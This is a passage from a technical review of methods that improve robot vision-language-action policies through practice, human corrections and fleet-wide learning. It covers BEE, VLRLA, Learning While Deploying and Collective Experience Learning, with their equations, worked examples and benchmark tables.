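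BEE then measures how far the actor's movement a is from the predicted correction â, the VLA's proposal plus the average change:

ρ = (1/D) · Σ (aⱼ − âⱼ)² / σⱼ²

D is the number of values in the chunk. Suppose two joints are each 0.1 away from the predicted correction, with a spread of 0.1 for the first and 0.3 for the second. The first adds 1 to the sum and the second only 0.11, so the actor must stay close to the operator on the first joint but has much more freedom on the second. Zhao and colleagues found a similar difference in corrections to one arm as it plugged in a phone charger. The most variable of its seven joints had about three times the spread of the most consistent one.

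The actor's loss becomes

−Q(s, a) + η·‖a − ã‖² + λ(s)·ρ

Here s is the situation and η plays the part of β in RL Token. The weight λ(s) comes from another small network. Training raises it in situations where ρ exceeds a fixed limit and lowers it elsewhere, so corrections have little influence where the actor already agrees with them. (BEE also divides the loss by 1 + λ(s) to keep large weights from making training unstable.)

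Zhao and colleagues compared the methods on three real tasks and one simulated task. Each figure is the percentage of successes in 60 trials.

| Task | Before practice | DSRL | RL Token | BEE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plugging in a phone charger | 90.0 | 93.3 | 58.3 | 100.0 |
| Hanging a snack packet on a rack | 0.0 | 13.3 | 21.7 | 85.0 |
| Aligning a cloth with a frame | 36.7 | 31.7 | 73.3 | 90.0 |
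| Placing a bowl on a plate (simulated) | 28.3 | 30.0 | 76.7 | 90.0 |
| Average | 38.8 | 42.1 | 57.5 | 91.2 |

All the methods started from the same fine-tuned copy of π0.5, an earlier Physical Intelligence model with public weights. Each had 90 attempts per real task and 45 on the simulated one. BEE and RL Token used about 20 of those attempts for corrections collected in advance, while DSRL, which doesn't use corrections, used them all for practice. During practice, operators controlled the robot for 30.5% of the time steps with BEE and 49% with RL Token, so a lack of human help doesn't explain RL Token's lower scores.

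RL Token's weak results in Zhao and colleagues' comparison may come from a lack of attempts. Xu and colleagues gave it at least 400 per task, more than four times as many. On the phone charger task, RL Token did worse than the model it started from, but reached 96.7% with about three times the data. Zhao and colleagues also had to write their own version of RL Token because no public code existed. Their results are good evidence that BEE learns more from a small number of attempts, but weaker evidence about which method would do better after several hours of practice. For the charger and the cloth, the scores cover only the hard part of the task.

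BEE also casts some doubt on how much the compression step matters. When Zhao and colleagues replaced the encoder with a simple average of the VLA's features, the robot did almost as well on the charger, and its performance on the snack packet fell less than with any other change they tried. Xu and colleagues had found a large drop in performance when they discarded the VLA's features altogether. Together, these results suggest that the features matter more than how they are compressed. *eRLT* (2026), which also trains small networks around a frozen VLA, reports that the layer and tokens the features come from affect how well online learning works.

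### VLRLA: learning without changing any weights

RL Token, DSRL and BEE all update a small network while the robot practises. *VLRLA* (Shi, Tang and colleagues, 2026) instead trains an added module beforehand and then freezes it along with the VLA, so only the module's memory changes in use. After each action chunk, the module takes in what the robot saw and did, the reward, and whether the attempt ended, and it carries this memory from one attempt to the next. Researchers call this in-context learning because the model's behaviour changes with the information in its input, much as a chatbot can pick up a format from examples in a prompt.

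In the version that Shi and colleagues use on real robots, the module adds a small change to the intermediate results that π0.5's vision-language network passes to its action expert. The action expert then generates a movement from the altered results. The change is zero at the start of training, so the robot begins by behaving as it did without the module.

The module has to learn in advance how to make use of experience. Shi and colleagues train it on sequences of attempts at the same task, arranged from worse to better. The loss is the usual flow-matching error, but the input includes the earlier attempts in the sequence. A module that has read several clumsy attempts learns to imitate the better one that came next. The idea comes from algorithm distillation, a 2022 method that trained a network on the full record of another program's learning. Shi and colleagues build their sequences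 in three ways:

- **From simulation.** They save a VLA's attempts at each stage while ordinary reinforcement learning improves it.
- **From staged corrections.** A person steers the robot for none, then a third, then two thirds, and finally all of each attempt. For fruit placement, the recorded success rate rose from 35% in the first stage to 93% in the last.
- **From relabelled demonstrations.** They put together successful recordings of different goals and change the instructions and rewards, so that an attempt counts as a failure if it reached the wrong goal.

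### VLRLA in simulation

Shi and colleagues trained one module on six simulated tasks and tested it on those and six others. The average success rate rose from 50.9% with the fine-tuned π0.5 to 63.4%. On the six unfamiliar tasks, it rose from 53.3% to 60.6%, about the same as the 60.8% for GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that changes the VLA's weights. They used eight A100 chips for GRPO.

The reward seems to have contributed little to the result on unfamiliar tasks. RoboTTT, another method that learns from the robot's recent history, reached 58.6% on those tasks without receiving any rewards. Shi and colleagues used their own implementation of RoboTTT, and its design differs in other ways, so the comparison shows only roughly what the reward adds.

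Further tests used a simpler version of VLRLA that replaces the action expert. When its memory was erased before each attempt, its success rate stayed near zero. When it could reuse only its memory of the first attempt, its success rate rose once and then levelled off. Loading the memory from one run into another run with a different arrangement of objects raised the starting success rate from about 55% to 70% on one task and from 65% to 85% on another. A robot could therefore start with another robot's memory of a task, although Shi and colleagues tested this only in simulation.

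### VLRLA on real robots

In the main real-world test, a robot arm had to put an apple, a starfruit or a grape into a bowl or onto a plate, with four attempts in a row so that memory could build up. The fine-tuned π0.5 succeeded in 21 of 45 runs. With VLRLA, the robot succeeded in 19 of 45 first attempts and 28 of 45 fourth attempts. The starfruit improved most, from 4 of 15 to 10 of 15, while the grape showed no steady trend. On the fourth attempt, VLRLA had seven more successes than π0.5, a difference that could be due to chance. VLRLA also did better than π0.5 in 25 runs with a pepper and a metal pot, neither of which appeared in its training data.

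Shi and colleagues made each fruit sequence by drawing one recording at random from each stage, so the better attempts were not responses to the particular mistakes before them. Another possible explanation is that the module learned to act more like the human demonstrations with each new attempt, whatever had gone wrong earlier.

An experiment with two plates rules this out for one narrow case. The instruction was "put the power adapter into the plate", but there was a green plate and a yellow one, and only the reward indicated which was correct. The training data included pairs of sequences with the same first attempt and opposite rewards, each followed by the appropriate choice. Over 44 runs, success increased after the first attempt, once the module had received a reward. Counting attempts would not have been enough to identify the correct plate. However, the robot only had to choose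 between two things it could already do, rather than discover a new movement, and the module had trained on that same choice.

VLRLA still needs a reward, so a person or an automated system has to judge whether each attempt succeeded, even when no engineer is training anything.

### What a small change can achieve

Training only a small network clearly saves computing. Physical Intelligence reports hundreds of updates a second on the robot itself, and BEE's training ran on a single RTX 4090D, a gaming graphics card. Whether it also saves robot time is less clear. *EXPO-FT* (Dong, Hung and colleagues, 2026) trains most of π0.5 as well as a small network that edits its output. The VLA generates eight action chunks, the small network makes an edited copy of each, and the robot carries out whichever of the 16 a critic scores highest. After an average of 19.1 minutes of online robot data per task,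 the robot succeeded in all 30 test attempts on each of eight tasks, including flipping a toy fried egg and plugging in a string of lights. The fine-tuned VLA alone had averaged 20.5 out of 30. The method used two H200 chips, 10 to 40 demonstrations per task, and people to correct the robot and reset some of the scenes. The paper does not compare the method with RL Token.

The concern that a frozen model limits improvement has been tested the most, and whether it holds depends on what the small network controls. It does hold for DSRL. In simulation, Wagenmaker and colleagues could steer even a model trained on poor demonstrations, provided that the model sometimes did the task. In Dong and colleagues' tests on real robots, DSRL averaged 19 out of 30 on four tasks, almost the same as the 18.8 it started from. Patil, Nakamoto and colleagues (2026), in *OGPO*, report that training the whole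 policy did much better in simulation than either choosing the noise or adding small edits to the actions. They argue that such partial methods learn quickly when the original policy already covers the best actions, but have trouble finding new behaviour. Nakamoto and two other *OGPO* authors also worked on DSRL, so the criticism comes partly from DSRL's own developers.

Networks that edit the movements directly can go further. With BEE, the robot went from never hanging the snack packet to succeeding 85% of the time, while the VLA stayed frozen. It learned from human corrections, so the experiment shows that a robot can gain a new skill with a frozen VLA, but not that it would have found the skill alone. RL Token's wiggle is better evidence of discovery, although it improved a task that the VLA could already do. In the most direct test of freezing, Dong and colleagues froze the VLA in their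 own system, and the system no longer reached 30 out of 30 in the same number of practice attempts. More practice might have closed the gap, and they still consider freezing a reasonable choice when computing is scarce.

The design itself makes a small change easy to undo, so no experiment is needed to show this. It matters for VLRLA because stored memories can also make a robot less safe. But switching off RL Token's actor restores only the frozen model, which engineers have already fine-tuned for the task before practice begins, not the original general model. RL Token's last training step, which teaches the VLA when to switch to the actor, changes the VLA again. To undo everything, engineers would also need to keep the earlier weights.

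Most of these small networks also handle only one task. Xu and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues trained a separate actor for each task, and RL Token's encoder leaves out the instruction because the instruction never changes. A robot with 20 skills might need 20 actors and a reliable way to switch between them. VLRLA is the exception because it uses one module for several tasks, but its real-robot tests used separate modules for the fruit and plate tasks.

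## Learning While Deploying: one model trained continually on 16 robots

Learning While Deploying trains one model for eight tasks, from stocking a freezer to mixing a cocktail, so the robots don't switch between separate small networks. The robotics company AgiBot announced it on 30 April 2026. Sixteen robots run the same policy, which is improved using attempts from all of them. Recap restarts training from the pretrained weights after each batch of attempts, whereas Learning While Deploying keeps training the same weights while the robots work. A robot making tea may therefore start an attempt with a newer version of the model than it used for the previous one.

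### The loop between robots and learner

Each robot has three cameras and two seven-jointed arms with grippers. When it finishes an attempt, it uploads the whole recording to a central computer, the learner. The reward is 1 if the attempt succeeded and 0 otherwise. An operator can take over during an attempt, and the recording includes the operator's movements. The learner draws roughly half of its training examples from these new recordings and half from an older store. After every 50 training steps, it sends new weights to all the robots, which load them between attempts so that the policy doesn't change partway through one.

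Wang and colleagues timed the loop during an eight-hour run with 1,604 attempts. Recordings took a median of 41 seconds to become ready for training, and new weights took a median of 38 seconds to reach a robot. What the model learns when one robot's teapot slips can therefore soon affect the other 15. A faulty update could spread just as fast, because the published procedure has no step for testing new weights before the robots load them.

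The loop builds on an earlier AgiBot system, *SOP* (Pan, Feng and colleagues, 2026), short for Scalable Online Post-training. SOP transfers recordings and weights but doesn't prescribe a training method. Pan and colleagues ran it on ten robots for three hours with human-gated DAgger and with Recap, sending out new weights every 25 steps. Each task got an equal share of the training. Within a task, the learner drew more heavily on new recordings when the model predicted them poorly, keeping their share between 20% and 80%. Human-gated DAgger did best, with success rates of 94% to 98% on grocery restocking, laundry folding and box assembly. According to AgiBot's *SOP* announcement, the trained robots then worked for more than 36 hours without human intervention.

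More robots made learning faster. On grocery restocking, one robot needed 174 minutes to reach 80% success, and four needed 72. Pan and colleagues call this near-linear, though four robots learned only 2.4 times as fast as one. They also gave a model pretrained on half of their data another 80 hours of demonstrations, which raised its success rate from 57.6% to 61.2%. Three hours of SOP raised it from 57.1% to 80.0%. Those are clock hours, so a fleet of four would have produced 12 robot-hours, and operators were correcting the robots as they went. Even so, practice improved the model much more per hour than additional demonstrations did.

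When SOP uses human-gated DAgger, it improves the model by imitation, so the model can't learn from a spilled cup unless someone shows the robot how to avoid the spill. Learning While Deploying keeps SOP's loop but replaces imitation with reinforcement learning.

### Preparing the model on old successes and failures

The training starts with π0.5, the same public Physical Intelligence model that BEE used. Wang and colleagues first fine-tune it on 337 hours of demonstrations covering all eight tasks. They then train it with offline reinforcement learning on 652 hours of data, made up of the demonstrations, 128 hours of attempts by earlier models, and 188 hours of "play", in which an operator deliberately explores ways of failing.

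About a third of the stored data counts as failure. The critic needs these examples because, if it had seen only well-poured tea, it would have no basis for giving a crooked pour a low score. Both the policy and the critic learn from failures in this stage, before the fleet starts work.

### What is the next situation worth?

The critic, Q(s, a), scores action chunk a, a one-second sequence of 30 movements, in situation s. Making tea takes several minutes and earns a single reward at the end, so training has to estimate the value of earlier chunks from later ones. A chunk's value is the reward it earns plus the value of the situation it leads to. That situation's value depends on what the robot does next, so training has to make an assumption about the robot's next actions.

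One option is to assume the robot will take the best possible action, found by searching for the chunk with the highest predicted score. But the critic has learned only from recorded actions, so its scores for any others are guesses. Suppose 100 untried ways of tilting the teapot are all really worth 0.5, and the critic's guesses are off by up to 0.2 in either direction. The highest guess will be close to 0.7. If training uses that number, the critic learns to overrate the movement before the tilt, then the movement before that. No robot tries the tilt during offline training, so nothing corrects the error.

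Averaging over the recorded actions avoids this problem but is too pessimistic. The average includes the deliberate failures, which a good policy wouldn't repeat.

Wang and colleagues choose a value between these two. Their method, distributional implicit value learning, trains a second network to predict how the critic's scores for recorded actions are spread in a given situation. No two recordings show exactly the same scene, so the network has to generalise from similar ones. It gives a probability to each of 201 bins between −0.1 and 1.1, and training minimises

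L_V = −log p(Q̄(s, a) | s)

where Q̄ is a slowly changing copy of the critic. The loss is low when the network gives a high probability to the score of the recorded chunk. The method then reads off a quantile, the value that a fraction κ of the scores don't exceed:

V_κ(s) = the smallest v for which P(score ≤ v | s) ≥ κ

This goes into the target for the critic:

target = r + γ³⁰ · V_κ(s′)

L_Q = (Q(s, a) − target)²

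Here r is the reward collected during the chunk and s′ is the situation after it. The discount γ is 0.9999 per movement. At 30 movements a second, a guaranteed success is worth 0.58 if it is three minutes away and 0.41 if it is five minutes away.

Suppose the recordings contain four equally common ways of gripping the teapot, with scores of 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 0.9. Their mean is 0.45. The 0.6-quantile is 0.4, because half of the scores are 0.3 or less and three quarters are 0.4 or less. The 0.9-quantile is 0.9. Taking a high quantile therefore means assuming that the robot will choose the best grip that a person or robot has already used.

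Recap's value function averages over its bins, so it estimates how well attempts in the data usually went. The quantile instead estimates how well an attempt could go if the robot chose its next movement about as well as in the better recordings.

### Less optimism where the scores are spread out

A 0.9-quantile is risky if the network has only a vague idea of the scores. The method therefore lowers κ when the predicted distribution is spread over many bins:

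κ = κ_base − α · H(s′), kept within fixed limits

H(s) = −(1 / log 201) · Σ pᵢ · log pᵢ

H, the normalised entropy, is 0 when one bin has all the probability and 1 when all bins have equal probability. Wang and colleagues set κ_base to 0.6 offline and 0.9 online, with α at 0.3. The four grips put equal probability in four bins, so H is 0.26 and the online κ is 0.82. The target would still use the 0.9 grip. If the probability were spread evenly over 100 bins, the online κ would fall to about 0.64.

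Entropy can't show why the scores are spread out. The network may have seen too few similar scenes, in which case caution makes sense. But the recorded grips may also really differ in quality, and then using the lower quantile reduces the target in a situation where choosing a good grip matters a lot.

Long tasks are also difficult because a five-minute attempt contains 300 chunks, and the target above carries the reward for a final success back only one chunk at a time. In the offline stage, Wang and colleagues therefore add up the rewards over ten chunks before using the quantile, so the reward passes back in 30 steps instead of 300. Online, they return to single chunks. They suggest that longer stretches may have worked less well online because a stretch can begin with the robot in control and end with an operator in control.

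In Learning While Deploying, the critic scores an operator's corrections the same way as the robot's own movements, by how the attempt turned out, whereas Recap treats every correction as good. But rescues could still mislead the critic. If operators regularly save a badly gripped teapot, those attempts end in success, and the critic may learn that a bad grip does little harm, even though a robot working without an operator would be more likely to fail after one.

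### From the critic's score to a better movement

The trained critic's gradient shows which small changes to a chunk would raise the chunk's score, such as tilting the teapot a little further. RL Token's actor outputs its movements in a single step, so training can use this gradient directly. A flow-matching model builds a chunk over several steps, so training has to work out how the velocity at each step should change.

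The obvious method is backpropagation, which passes the gradient back through the steps and multiplies it by each step's sensitivity. Over ten steps, a factor of 1.5 per step would make the gradient about 58 times as large, while a factor of 0.5 would shrink it to about a thousandth of its size. The sensitivities also depend on the network being trained, so a bad update can distort the gradients for the next one.

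Li and Levine (2026), in *Q-learning with Adjoint Matching*, get round this with a second flow, called the reference, which only learns to imitate the recorded actions. They aim for a policy that favours high-scoring actions without straying far from what the reference would do:

π_new(a | s) ∝ π_ref(a | s) · exp(λ · Q(s, a))

Suppose the reference policy is equally likely to choose a grip that scores 0.4 and one that scores 0.9. With λ = 5, the new policy would choose the better grip about 12 times as often as the other. An action that the reference policy never produces keeps a probability of zero, however highly the critic scores it.

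To train towards this policy, Li and Levine start at the finished chunk, where a quantity g equals the critic's gradient multiplied by −λ. They carry g back towards the initial noise using the reference's sensitivities instead of the new policy's:

dg/dτ = −∇ₓ(2·v_ref − x/τ) · g

Here τ runs from 0 for pure noise to 1 for the finished chunk, x is the half-finished chunk and v_ref is the reference's velocity. The calculation still passes through every step, but the new policy's own network no longer affects it, so a bad update to the policy can't make the next one worse in this way. The new velocity, v_new, then learns to minimise

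Σ ‖2·(v_new − v_ref)/σ + σ·g‖², with σ² = 2(1 − τ)/τ

Each term in the sum is zero when

v_new = v_ref − ((1 − τ)/τ) · g

This gives the network a target velocity at each step, much as ordinary flow-matching training does. At τ = 0.5, a reference velocity of 0.4 and g = −0.1 would give a target of 0.5. The method also doesn't require the probability of a chunk.

Li and Levine tested this on 50 simulated tasks, including stacking cubes and steering legged robots through mazes. Their method averaged 44 out of 100. A version that used the new policy's own sensitivities, which amounts to backpropagation, scored 35. A method that weighted recorded actions by their advantage and ignored the gradient scored 8. The gradient clearly contains useful information, and taking the sensitivities from the reference makes it easier to use.

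Wang and colleagues adapted Li and Levine's method. Learning While Deploying freezes the reference after the first fine-tuning on demonstrations instead of training it alongside the policy. It also generates the practice chunks with the frozen reference instead of the current policy, which keeps them close to the kind of movement the critic has learned to score. But Li and Levine's proof that training arrives at the intended policy assumes chunks from the current policy, so it doesn't directly cover Learning While Deploying.

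### When the critic is wrong

Li and Levine warn that the method can become unstable if the critic's gradient is unreliable, and they limit the size of each update to reduce this risk. *Trust Region Q Adjoint Matching* (2026) adds an explicit limit on how far training may move the policy.

In *Q-Learning with Scalar Adjoint Matching*, Dong, Yoon and colleagues (2026) drop the backward calculation, which takes more computation for larger models. They found that changing one number in a half-finished chunk mainly affects the velocity of that same number, so they use the critic's gradient multiplied by −τ as g. This shortcut worked badly on simulated manipulation until they also trained the critic to score the policy's own actions lower relative to recorded ones. With both changes, the method averaged 75% success on the 50 simulated tasks, compared with 68% for the best older method. It also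 improved a VLA on all three tasks they tried on a real two-armed robot.

Their results point to a possible weakness in Learning While Deploying. The quantile keeps untried actions out of the critic's targets, but the policy update still uses the critic's gradient at a chunk the model generated, where the critic's estimates may be unreliable. When Dong and colleagues tried a critic trained only on recorded actions, it did little to fix their shortcut. AgiBot's version keeps the full backward calculation and may be less sensitive to such errors.

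### The parts that stay fixed online

The offline stage trains the whole policy. Once the fleet is working, Wang and colleagues freeze the policy's vision-language network and update only the action expert, which has about 300 million parameters. The critic and the network that predicts the spread of scores are still trained in full, but they run only on the central computer.

Freezing the vision-language network reduces the compute needed for updates and preserves what the model has learned about pictures and words. But the tasks still share one action expert, so an update prompted by a spill while pouring tea can change how the robot handles a carton when stocking the freezer.

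### Four hours of practice

In the main experiment, four robots worked on grocery tasks: filling a shelf, putting back misplaced items, stocking a freezer and stocking an open cooler. Three robots worked on each of the four long tasks, which took three to five minutes each: brewing tea, making juice, mixing a cocktail and packing shoes. An online run took four hours and produced about 60 robot-hours of recordings. Every method started from π0.5 fine-tuned on the same demonstrations.

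| Method | Grocery average | Tea | Juice | Cocktail | Shoes | Long-task average | All eight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 0.84 | 0.64 | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Human-gated DAgger | 0.96 | 0.60 | 0.66 | 0.76 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.85 |
| Recap, adapted to several tasks | 0.95 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.77 | 0.85 |
| Learning While Deploying, offline only | 0.97 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
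| Learning While Deploying, online | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.93 | 0.92 | 0.91 | 0.95 |

The grocery scores are success rates, but the long-task scores average how well the robot did each step. Evaluators divided each long task into five to eight steps and gave 1 for a step done well, 0.5 for one with a small flaw or a single retry, and 0 for a failure. A robot that did seven of eight tea-making steps well but failed to serve the tea would score 0.875. An average of 0.91 therefore doesn't mean that the robot finished the task 91% of the time. If every step either succeeded outright or failed, independently of the others, that average would mean that 62% of five-step attempts and 47% of eight-step attempts had no failed step. Half marks would change those figures.

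On the grocery tasks, learning from human corrections with human-gated DAgger worked nearly as well as reinforcement learning, as SOP's results would suggest. It fell further behind on the long tasks, where it helped a great deal with the shoes but left the juice score unchanged and slightly lowered the tea score. Wang and colleagues think this is because people corrected the robots inconsistently and in too few situations. The offline stage of their own method also used 316 hours of old attempts and play that the DAgger version didn't, so the gap between 0.73 and 0.91 reflects extra data as well as a different way of learning.

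The online stage added less than a tenth to the existing recordings but raised the average on long tasks from 0.79 to 0.91. New attempts show the current model's mistakes, which may explain why so few hours helped so much. But the online model also had more training and used a higher quantile, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the new recordings.

The robots also became faster. On the long tasks, the average attempt took 23.75 seconds less than with supervised fine-tuning, a reduction of roughly a tenth. Failed attempts count towards this average, up to a time limit, so fewer failures may explain part of the difference.

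### What the value learning contributed

Wang and colleagues also replaced the distribution with a single number weighted towards the higher scores, as in the older method implicit Q-learning. This version averaged 0.72 on the long tasks after offline training and 0.78 after online training, compared with 0.79 and 0.91 for the full method. The distribution therefore seems to matter most once new data starts to arrive. On the grocery tasks, it made a difference of only 0.01 or 0.02.

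In another test they kept the distribution but fixed κ at 0.52, its average during offline training. The offline score over all eight tasks fell from 0.88 to 0.84, the same as the single-number version. By this measure, the distribution helped offline mainly because it let the method adjust its optimism to the situation. On the long tasks alone, the fixed version scored 0.77, between the single-number version's 0.72 and the full method's 0.79, so the distribution may help a little by itself. They didn't run this test online, where the gain was largest.

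### How close this was to real use

AgiBot's announcement describes a home robot that brews tea in the morning and mixes cocktails at night, in a kitchen with a higher counter than the one it trained on. The experiment was a step towards that, using real robots and real ingredients, with some variation in where things stood. But the researchers arranged the sites and chose the tasks, and people could step in whenever an attempt was going wrong. Four hours is also too short to show whether a continually trained model would still be improving after a month.

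The reward depends only on whether the task succeeded and, through the discount, how soon. A robot that nearly knocks over the hot water scores as well as a careful one if both take the same time to make the tea. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't explicitly model safety and say reliable use will require learning and control methods that do.

The need for operators also limits fleet size in practice. If each robot needs someone ready to take over, a company that adds robots must also add people. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) tries to remove this constraint with a fleet of up to 96 robots.

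## Collective Experience Learning: 96 robots without new human corrections

*Learning from Fleet Experience*, posted in October 2026 by researchers from Tsinghua University, AgiBot and Infinigence AI, describes a way to improve a growing fleet of robots without adding people to correct them. The method, Collective Experience Learning, pools the robots' recordings and trains the model to imitate only actions that the robots took by themselves.

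Before fleet learning began, the researchers trained a separate starting policy for each of five tasks. They fine-tuned π0 on human demonstrations, then improved it with human-gated DAgger, in which operators corrected several robots at once. During fleet learning, operators marked each attempt as a success or failure, reset the scene and watched for danger, but gave no new demonstrations or corrections. The researchers also kept the earlier human recordings out of the new training data.

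People still have to label and reset every attempt, so their work grows with the fleet. In the largest run, 96 robots finished 24 attempts a minute, and all of them stopped for an hour at noon while the operators had lunch. Judging whether a phone box is properly packed takes less skill than steering two robot arms through the job, so the work should be easier to staff. But the paper doesn't give the number of operators, so it doesn't show how many robots one person could look after. The robots were also at a single site set up for collecting data. 孙, 张 and colleagues (2026) describe the project as a prototype test in *百台机器人如何“向同伴学习”？*, a feature from the Chinese news agency Xinhua.

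### Using failures to choose which successes to imitate

Recap trains on bad actions with a "negative" label. Collective Experience Learning never trains on failed actions at all. A failure only affects which successful recordings the model sees more often:

1. A robot fails, perhaps because the lid of a phone box topples as the robot tries to close it. The system takes up to 90 camera frames, about three seconds, from near the end of the recording.
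2. A frozen image-recognition network turns each frame into a list of numbers, with similar lists for similar scenes.
3. The system searches the successful attempts in the fleet's pooled recordings for the ten stretches that best match the failure.
4. It extends each stretch by a second in both directions and raises the priority of the action chunks inside.
5. The model trains on successful chunks with the usual flow-matching loss, drawing those with a high priority more often. The robots receive new weights every 500 training steps.

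To match two recordings, the system compares their frames in order and looks for the stretch with the smallest total difference. Suppose each frame's list were a single number, and the frames before the lid fell were 2, 5 and 9. If a successful attempt contained the frames 1, 2, 6, 9 and 4, the best match would be 2, 6, 9, with a total difference of 0 + 1 + 0 = 1. The researchers typically use only every third frame of both recordings. This cuts the number of comparisons to a ninth, and it made the search about six times as fast.

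Each matched stretch raises the priority w of the chunks it overlaps:

w_new = 0.88 · w_old + (the fraction of the chunk inside each matched stretch, added up)

A new chunk starts with a priority of 0.5. If a chunk of lid-closing lies fully inside two matched stretches and half inside a third, its priority rises to 0.44 + 2.5 = 2.94. A chunk of picking up the manual that matches no failure drops to 0.44. The model then trains on the lid chunk nearly seven times as often as on the manual chunk. The factor of 0.88 gradually reduces the influence of old matches as new failures come in, so training can shift to other steps once the robots have mastered the lid.

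This method needs no value function or critic, but it can miss the cause of a failure because the operator's label doesn't show when the trouble began. If the robot lays the manual in the box crookedly and the lid won't close a minute later, the three-second clip shows the lid, and the model gets more training on closing lids rather than on placing the manual. Recap's value function can in principle detect the earlier mistake.

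### Results on five tasks

The researchers tested each policy in 120 attempts without human help, using two robots that had supplied no training data. Both had the same design as the rest of the fleet, so the tests show that the improvement carries over to other robots of that design, but not whether it carries over to different designs. Six people also did each task 20 times by remote control. The table gives success rates in percent.

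| Task | After demonstrations | After corrections | After fleet learning | Robots in fleet | People steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Putting two roses and a leaf in a vase | 35.8 | 98.3 | 99.2 | 16 | 90.8 |
| Folding a T-shirt | 65.0 | 85.8 | 98.3 | 16 | 82.5 |
| Plugging in a charger and unplugging a phone | 15.8 | 60.0 | 97.5 | 16 | 71.7 |
| Fixing two screws in a stool | 63.3 | 81.7 | 93.3 | 32 | 83.3 |
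| Packing a phone and accessories | 1.7 | 79.2 | 98.3 | 96 | 75.0 |
| Average | 36.3 | 81.0 | 97.3 | | 80.7 |

Human corrections produced most of the gain, raising the average success rate by 45 percentage points, compared with 16 for fleet learning. But fleet learning cut the average failure rate from 19.0% to 2.7%, so in use a person would have to step in about a seventh as often. On the flower task, fleet learning added only one success because corrections had already brought the robot to 118 out of 120.

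The trained robots beat the average operator steering the same hardware on every task, but not always the best one. On phone packing, individual operators ranged from 5 to 19 successes out of 20, and on every task at least one person succeeded 19 or 20 times. The rules may also have lowered people's scores, because on three tasks a trial failed if there was no progress for more than eight seconds during a step. An operator who stopped to judge the angle of a plug could fail that way. Beating a person who is steering a robot is also a lower standard than beating a person who is packing a box by hand.

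Fleet learning also beat the researchers' own versions of RL Token and Recap on all five tasks, though both trained on much less new experience.

### More robots or more data?

The phone-packing task has the widest range of fleet sizes. All the fleets started from the same policy, which succeeded 79.2% of the time.

| Robots | 4 | 8 | 16 | 32 | 64 | 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success after fleet learning (%) | 50.8 | 70.8 | 86.7 | 92.5 | 95.0 | 98.3 |

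With four or eight robots, training made the policy worse. On every other task, the smallest fleet also ended below its starting point, although by only two successes in 120 attempts on the flower task. The researchers suggest that small fleets don't collect enough varied successes to match the different ways the robots fail. So the method may not help a company with five robots.

Human corrections did not scale as well. When the researchers went from 8 to 16 robots during human-gated DAgger, success at phone packing rose only from 65.0% to 67.5%, and success at stool assembly fell from 80.0% to 63.3%. They think operators may have had too many robots to watch, the problem Collective Experience Learning aims to solve. The data had also changed, so this is only one possible explanation.

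The experiment can't separate the effect of more robots from that of more data. Each robot collected data for the same length of time, so 96 robots supplied about six times as much experience as 16. Separating the two effects would have required running 16 robots for six times as long. Larger fleets also had more room to store recordings, because the system added one training process for every four robots, and each process kept its own 350,000 most recent frames.

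Some evidence suggests that variety matters. Robots of the same model differ slightly in hardware and calibration, and in the 96-robot run some succeeded in most attempts while others failed in most. When the researchers collected corrections on a single robot, success at phone charging on the test robots fell from 15.8% to 0.8%. They suspect that the model had adapted too closely to one robot's surroundings and one operator's habits. But a single robot also supplies the least data, so this result also doesn't separate the effect of variety from the effect of the amount of data.

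The distinction matters little to a company that already owns 96 robots, because using all of them gets the data sooner. It matters more to a company with 16 robots that must choose between buying more and waiting longer.

Adapting to a new location could be harder than adapting to a new robot. AgiBot reports that fleets using SOP, its earlier training system, became slower and less successful when moved to unfamiliar places, then recovered after a few hours of further training. The researchers haven't tested whether robots using Collective Experience Learning would recover as quickly without human corrections.

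### Keeping 96 robots running

Faults are common in a fleet of this size. The 96-robot run lasted just under seven hours, excluding a lunch break, and the researchers recorded 30 faults on 22 robots. Nineteen began with a computer or network problem, such as a lost connection, and nine with hardware, such as a joint or battery. Some faults stopped several robots at once, as when a computer ran out of memory and stopped four, which did not return before the run ended. If faults that began within two minutes of each other count as one event, an event occurred every 22 minutes on average.

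The fleet lost 8.3 of about 660 robot-hours, or 1.3%, to these faults. The loss was small because the system restarts only the affected robot's software while the others keep working. In the ten minutes after a typical fault, the fleet completed 99% as many attempts as in the ten minutes before. The researchers estimated from the recorded timings that the fleet would have completed 74% as many attempts if all the robots had stopped for ten minutes after each fault. If every robot had been required to finish an attempt before each update, the fleet would have completed only 33% as many, mainly because some attempts and resets take much longer than others.

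When one robot restarts while the rest keep working, it could receive a movement computed before the restart. Servers in a distant data centre compute the movements, so an answer can arrive after the process that requested it has crashed. Suppose a robot's control process crashes while the robot is holding a lid over a box. An operator resets the scene, and a replacement process starts. If the replacement received the old answer, the arm would press down as if it were still holding the lid. The recording would also pair the new picture with a movement meant for the old one, and if the attempt succeeded, the model would learn to imitate that movement. Neither mistake would trigger an error message. To prevent both, the system labels every request with the identity of the process that made it, and a replacement process discards any answer to an earlier process's request.

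The 1.3% covers only faults in individual robots and the computers beside them, not a failure of the data centre or the single link to it, which could stop the whole fleet at once. Outside the lunch break, an average of 65 of the 96 robots were moving at any time. Most of the others were between attempts, often waiting for a reset, so faster resets would add far more robot time than better fault handling.

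### When imitating successes makes a policy worse

To test whether matching failures to successes helps, the researchers trained a version that drew all of the robots' successful chunks equally often. With 16 robots on phone packing, this lowered the score from the starting policy's 79.2% to 64.2%, while the full method raised it to 86.7%.

In theory, this shouldn't happen. Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves that a policy that exactly imitates the successful attempts of the previous policy can't succeed less often. If the method fails, it should do so by hardly changing the policy. The new probability of an action is

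π_new(a | s) = π_old(a | s) · Q(s, a) / V(s)

Here Q(s, a) is the chance of eventual success after taking action a in situation s, and V(s) is the chance of success from that situation overall. Suppose a robot sets the lid down at a shallow angle 30% of the time and at a steep angle 70% of the time. The shallow angle succeeds 90% of the time and the steep angle 30%, so overall success is 48%. Of every 48 successes, 27 used the shallow angle, so the new policy uses it 56% of the time and succeeds 64% of the time. A second round would raise success to 78%.

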